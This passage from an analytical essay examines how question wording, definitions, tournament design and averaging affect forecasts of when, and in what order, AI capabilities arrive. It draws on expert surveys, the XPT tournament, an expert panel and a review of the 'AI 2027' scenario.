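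Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, which was more than 60 years in all three surveys, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have pictured physical work, or widespread adoption, when they read "occupation".

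The wording even produced an impossible order. In 2016, respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 45 years, but to replace AI researchers only in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region. AI research consists of tasks, so machines can't outperform people at every task before they are able to replace AI researchers. Anyone who had compared the two answers would have noticed the contradiction, but different groups answered the two questions.

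Another wording effect appears throughout the surveys. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the chance that it would be reached by a fixed year. In 2023, respondents who were asked for a year put machines that outperform people at every task 17 years away, while those who were asked for a chance put them 34 years away. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

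Levermore looked at ten of the 2016 milestones and found that the second form of the question gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. Doubling every waiting time would have kept the order the same, but these uneven shifts could reverse two milestones with similar dates. The choice of which answers to combine also matters. The published 2016 median for school essays, which averages both forms, was 2026, while Alexander's was 2023, the year Alexander says AI managed it. The two sets of medians also put poker and Angry Birds in different orders.

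Changes in wording between surveys cause similar problems. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, describes a 2019 survey in which the date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's surveys, notes in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang's team reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI. Some of the 14-year change may be due to the new wording.

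People can read the same wording differently and so disagree about which capability came first. In both 2016 and 2023, the mathematics milestone was to prove publishable theorems routinely and without help, including coming up with the theorems. Someone who ignores the last condition, as the survey table does, can say that AI was proving publishable theorems at least a few weeks before it helped settle the Riemann hypothesis. If the condition is kept, the Riemann hypothesis may come first, because proving a conjecture that people have already stated doesn't show that AI can choose a good one.

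Definitions matter more as a capability gets closer. Cotra, in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, argues that someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can double or triple the median wait by changing the definition. Cotra defines three thresholds by imagining that a whole sector loses its human workers:

- **Adequacy:** AI can keep making some progress alone, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people.
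- **Supremacy:** the sector would produce more without people, because they only get in the way.

Cotra expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Forecasters who agree about what AI will do could therefore predict a wait of two years or five, depending on which threshold they mean. Cotra expected AI to reach the same thresholds later in producing chips, power and everything else it needs, because that work requires robots with many physical skills. Forecasters who expect the same developments could still disagree about whether research or production comes first, if one means supremacy in research and another means adequacy in production.

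### The forecasting tournament and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people with better forecasting records. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI and other dangers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median date for advanced AI was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among the experts.

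Tournament participants also forecast the cost of computation, spending on the largest training runs and improvements in algorithms. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's biological anchors model, keeping Cotra's estimates of how much computation training would require. The model gave a 35% chance of enough computation for transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, a faster forecast than the superforecasters gave when asked directly. Some of the forecasts about inputs already looked inaccurate by 2023.

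Forecasters could be wrong about computation and still predict the order of capabilities correctly. But the tournament's headline forecasts can't be used to test a predicted order, because they cover only one milestone, advanced AI.

The institute's newer expert panel has produced quicker results. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, settled the question 14 years before the deadline. Spread evenly over the period, the 60% would have implied only about a 5% chance of success by November 2026.

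The experts disagreed widely about this question. One quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Those who gave high probabilities often mentioned that mathematics is verifiable and clearly structured, which makes it easier to train for. Those who gave low ones often thought the problems would need deep conceptual breakthroughs, a judgment based mostly on how impressive a solution would be.

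Experts also underestimated coding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert forecast for AI scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though later sets of problems may be harder. The experts correctly expected coding to reach the forecast level before the Millennium problem was solved, but both happened many years earlier than they forecast.

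Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel came to expect larger effects from AI, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The institute asked the panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but the institute corrected the text after readers objected. The two figures can differ, because someone who is 90% sure of moderate progress could still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

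### The "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a sequence of AI capabilities. In mid-2025, unreliable personal assistants appear, and coding and research agents begin to change those professions. By late 2025, a leading company has a model that is especially good at AI research, can also hack well and could help terrorists design biological weapons. In 2027, AI takes over coding entirely and becomes superintelligent later that year.

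In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecast. It estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. As predicted, assistants struggled to find users and use of coding agents grew quickly.

Some predictions ran later than others, which changed part of the order. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5% at that point and still only 81% at the end of the year. By then OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Revenue therefore reached its predicted level before the benchmark score did, although the scenario had the score coming first. According to a reply published by Second Thoughts (2026), revenue has since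 moved further ahead of the scenario.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, a forum post that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, describes a larger shift, in which most predictions about capabilities were running late but those about safety and security generally were not. Its main example is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The comparison applies different standards, since one striking discovery is enough to confirm a prediction about hacking, while a benchmark prediction fails if the score is a few points short. But the pattern fits later events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

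The scenario's prediction about biological weapons is a weaker success. The AI Futures Project counted it as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had applied stricter safety levels to their models. But companies apply those levels as a precaution, and the AI models of summer 2025 gave beginners in a laboratory no measurable benefit. The scenario expected both hacking and practical help with making a virus in late 2025, and while hacking has clearly arrived, help with making a virus may not have.

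The end of the sequence is still unsettled, and forecasts of its date have moved later and then earlier again. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the forecasters moved it later still to allow for slower growth in computation. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had expected slower progress from the start, notes that the forecasters moved towards its view during 2025 and then back again in early 2026. By November they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, much as the original scenario had. They never changed the order of coding, research and superintelligence, but each step builds on the one before.

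### What might improve a forecast of order

Forecasters can keep fear out of a forecast by estimating what each capability needs before discussing the harm it could do. The surveys weren't designed to test whether this works. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked about the effects of advanced AI on human welfare before asking about the 32 milestones. The milestones were mostly harmless, so this order probably biased the answers little. A future survey could randomly assign half the respondents to discuss harm first and compare the two orders. The experiments with poisoned apples suggest that the difference might be small.

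Estimating requirements separately can also reveal disagreements that a single date hides. Superforecasters' inputs implied faster progress than their own overall forecasts, so either they doubted Cotra's training requirements or at least one of the two forecasts was wrong. The comparison can't show which forecast was better.

Researchers could also ask forecasters which of two capabilities will come first. Each person in the 2023 survey gave dates for only four of the 39 tasks, so the published order compares answers from largely different people. This adds noise because respondents' timelines differ widely. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those educated in North America expected it to take 74. Someone who compares two capabilities applies the same assumptions to both, so many of those differences should cancel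 out.

Researchers can't ask about every pair in depth because there are too many. The 39 tasks make 741 pairs, so if each of the 2,778 respondents had compared four pairs, each pair would have had only about 15 answers. Researchers could concentrate on pairs with similar median dates, where the order is most in doubt. They could also use the existing data, since anyone who gave dates for four tasks in effect ranked six pairs. The main results of the three surveys don't include such a ranking, so its accuracy hasn't been tested.

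Direct questions would also let forecasters give a probability for each pair, which can then be graded with a Brier score, where lower is better. In the earlier example, a forecaster who gives contract drafting a 0.94 chance of coming first scores 0.004 if right and 0.88 if wrong. One who says 0.76 scores 0.06 or 0.58. Over many such pairs, saying 0.94 scores better than saying 0.76 only if the forecaster is right more than 85% of the time. The researchers in these surveys were right about 72% of the time, so forecasters should reserve 0.94 for pairs with unusually good evidence.

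The evidence for defining what counts as arrival is stronger, because a vague definition makes even past events hard to score. Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by early 2023, but considered anything from 7 to 15 plausible. Much of the uncertainty came from the word "feasible", since a laboratory could be able to do something without having done it or told anyone. A forecast of first public demonstration would be easier to check, though it would also depend on what developers chose to attempt.

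People may not use a definition even when it is clear. Both questions about human-level AI had precise definitions, but the answers were still 69 years apart. Forecasters could reduce this problem by giving one example that would count and one that wouldn't, and by using the same test for every capability on the list.

Averaging forecasts has the best general support. Grace and colleagues say it is well established that combined predictions can be much more accurate than those of a random individual. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about AI progress in 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern about AI. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives more weight to people who have been right before. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 Metaculus questions in which the site's forecasts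 clearly beat a simple statistical rule, by 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI.

Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has a standard deviation of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the typical error from 1 to about 0.71, and adding another thousand hardly helps. The 2022 survey had hundreds of respondents, and their forecasts still missed what ChatGPT would do within months. Forecasters who think alike about robots will also make the same mistake about where laundry falls in the order, so a useful average has to include people who reason differently, such as roboticists as well as language-model researchers.
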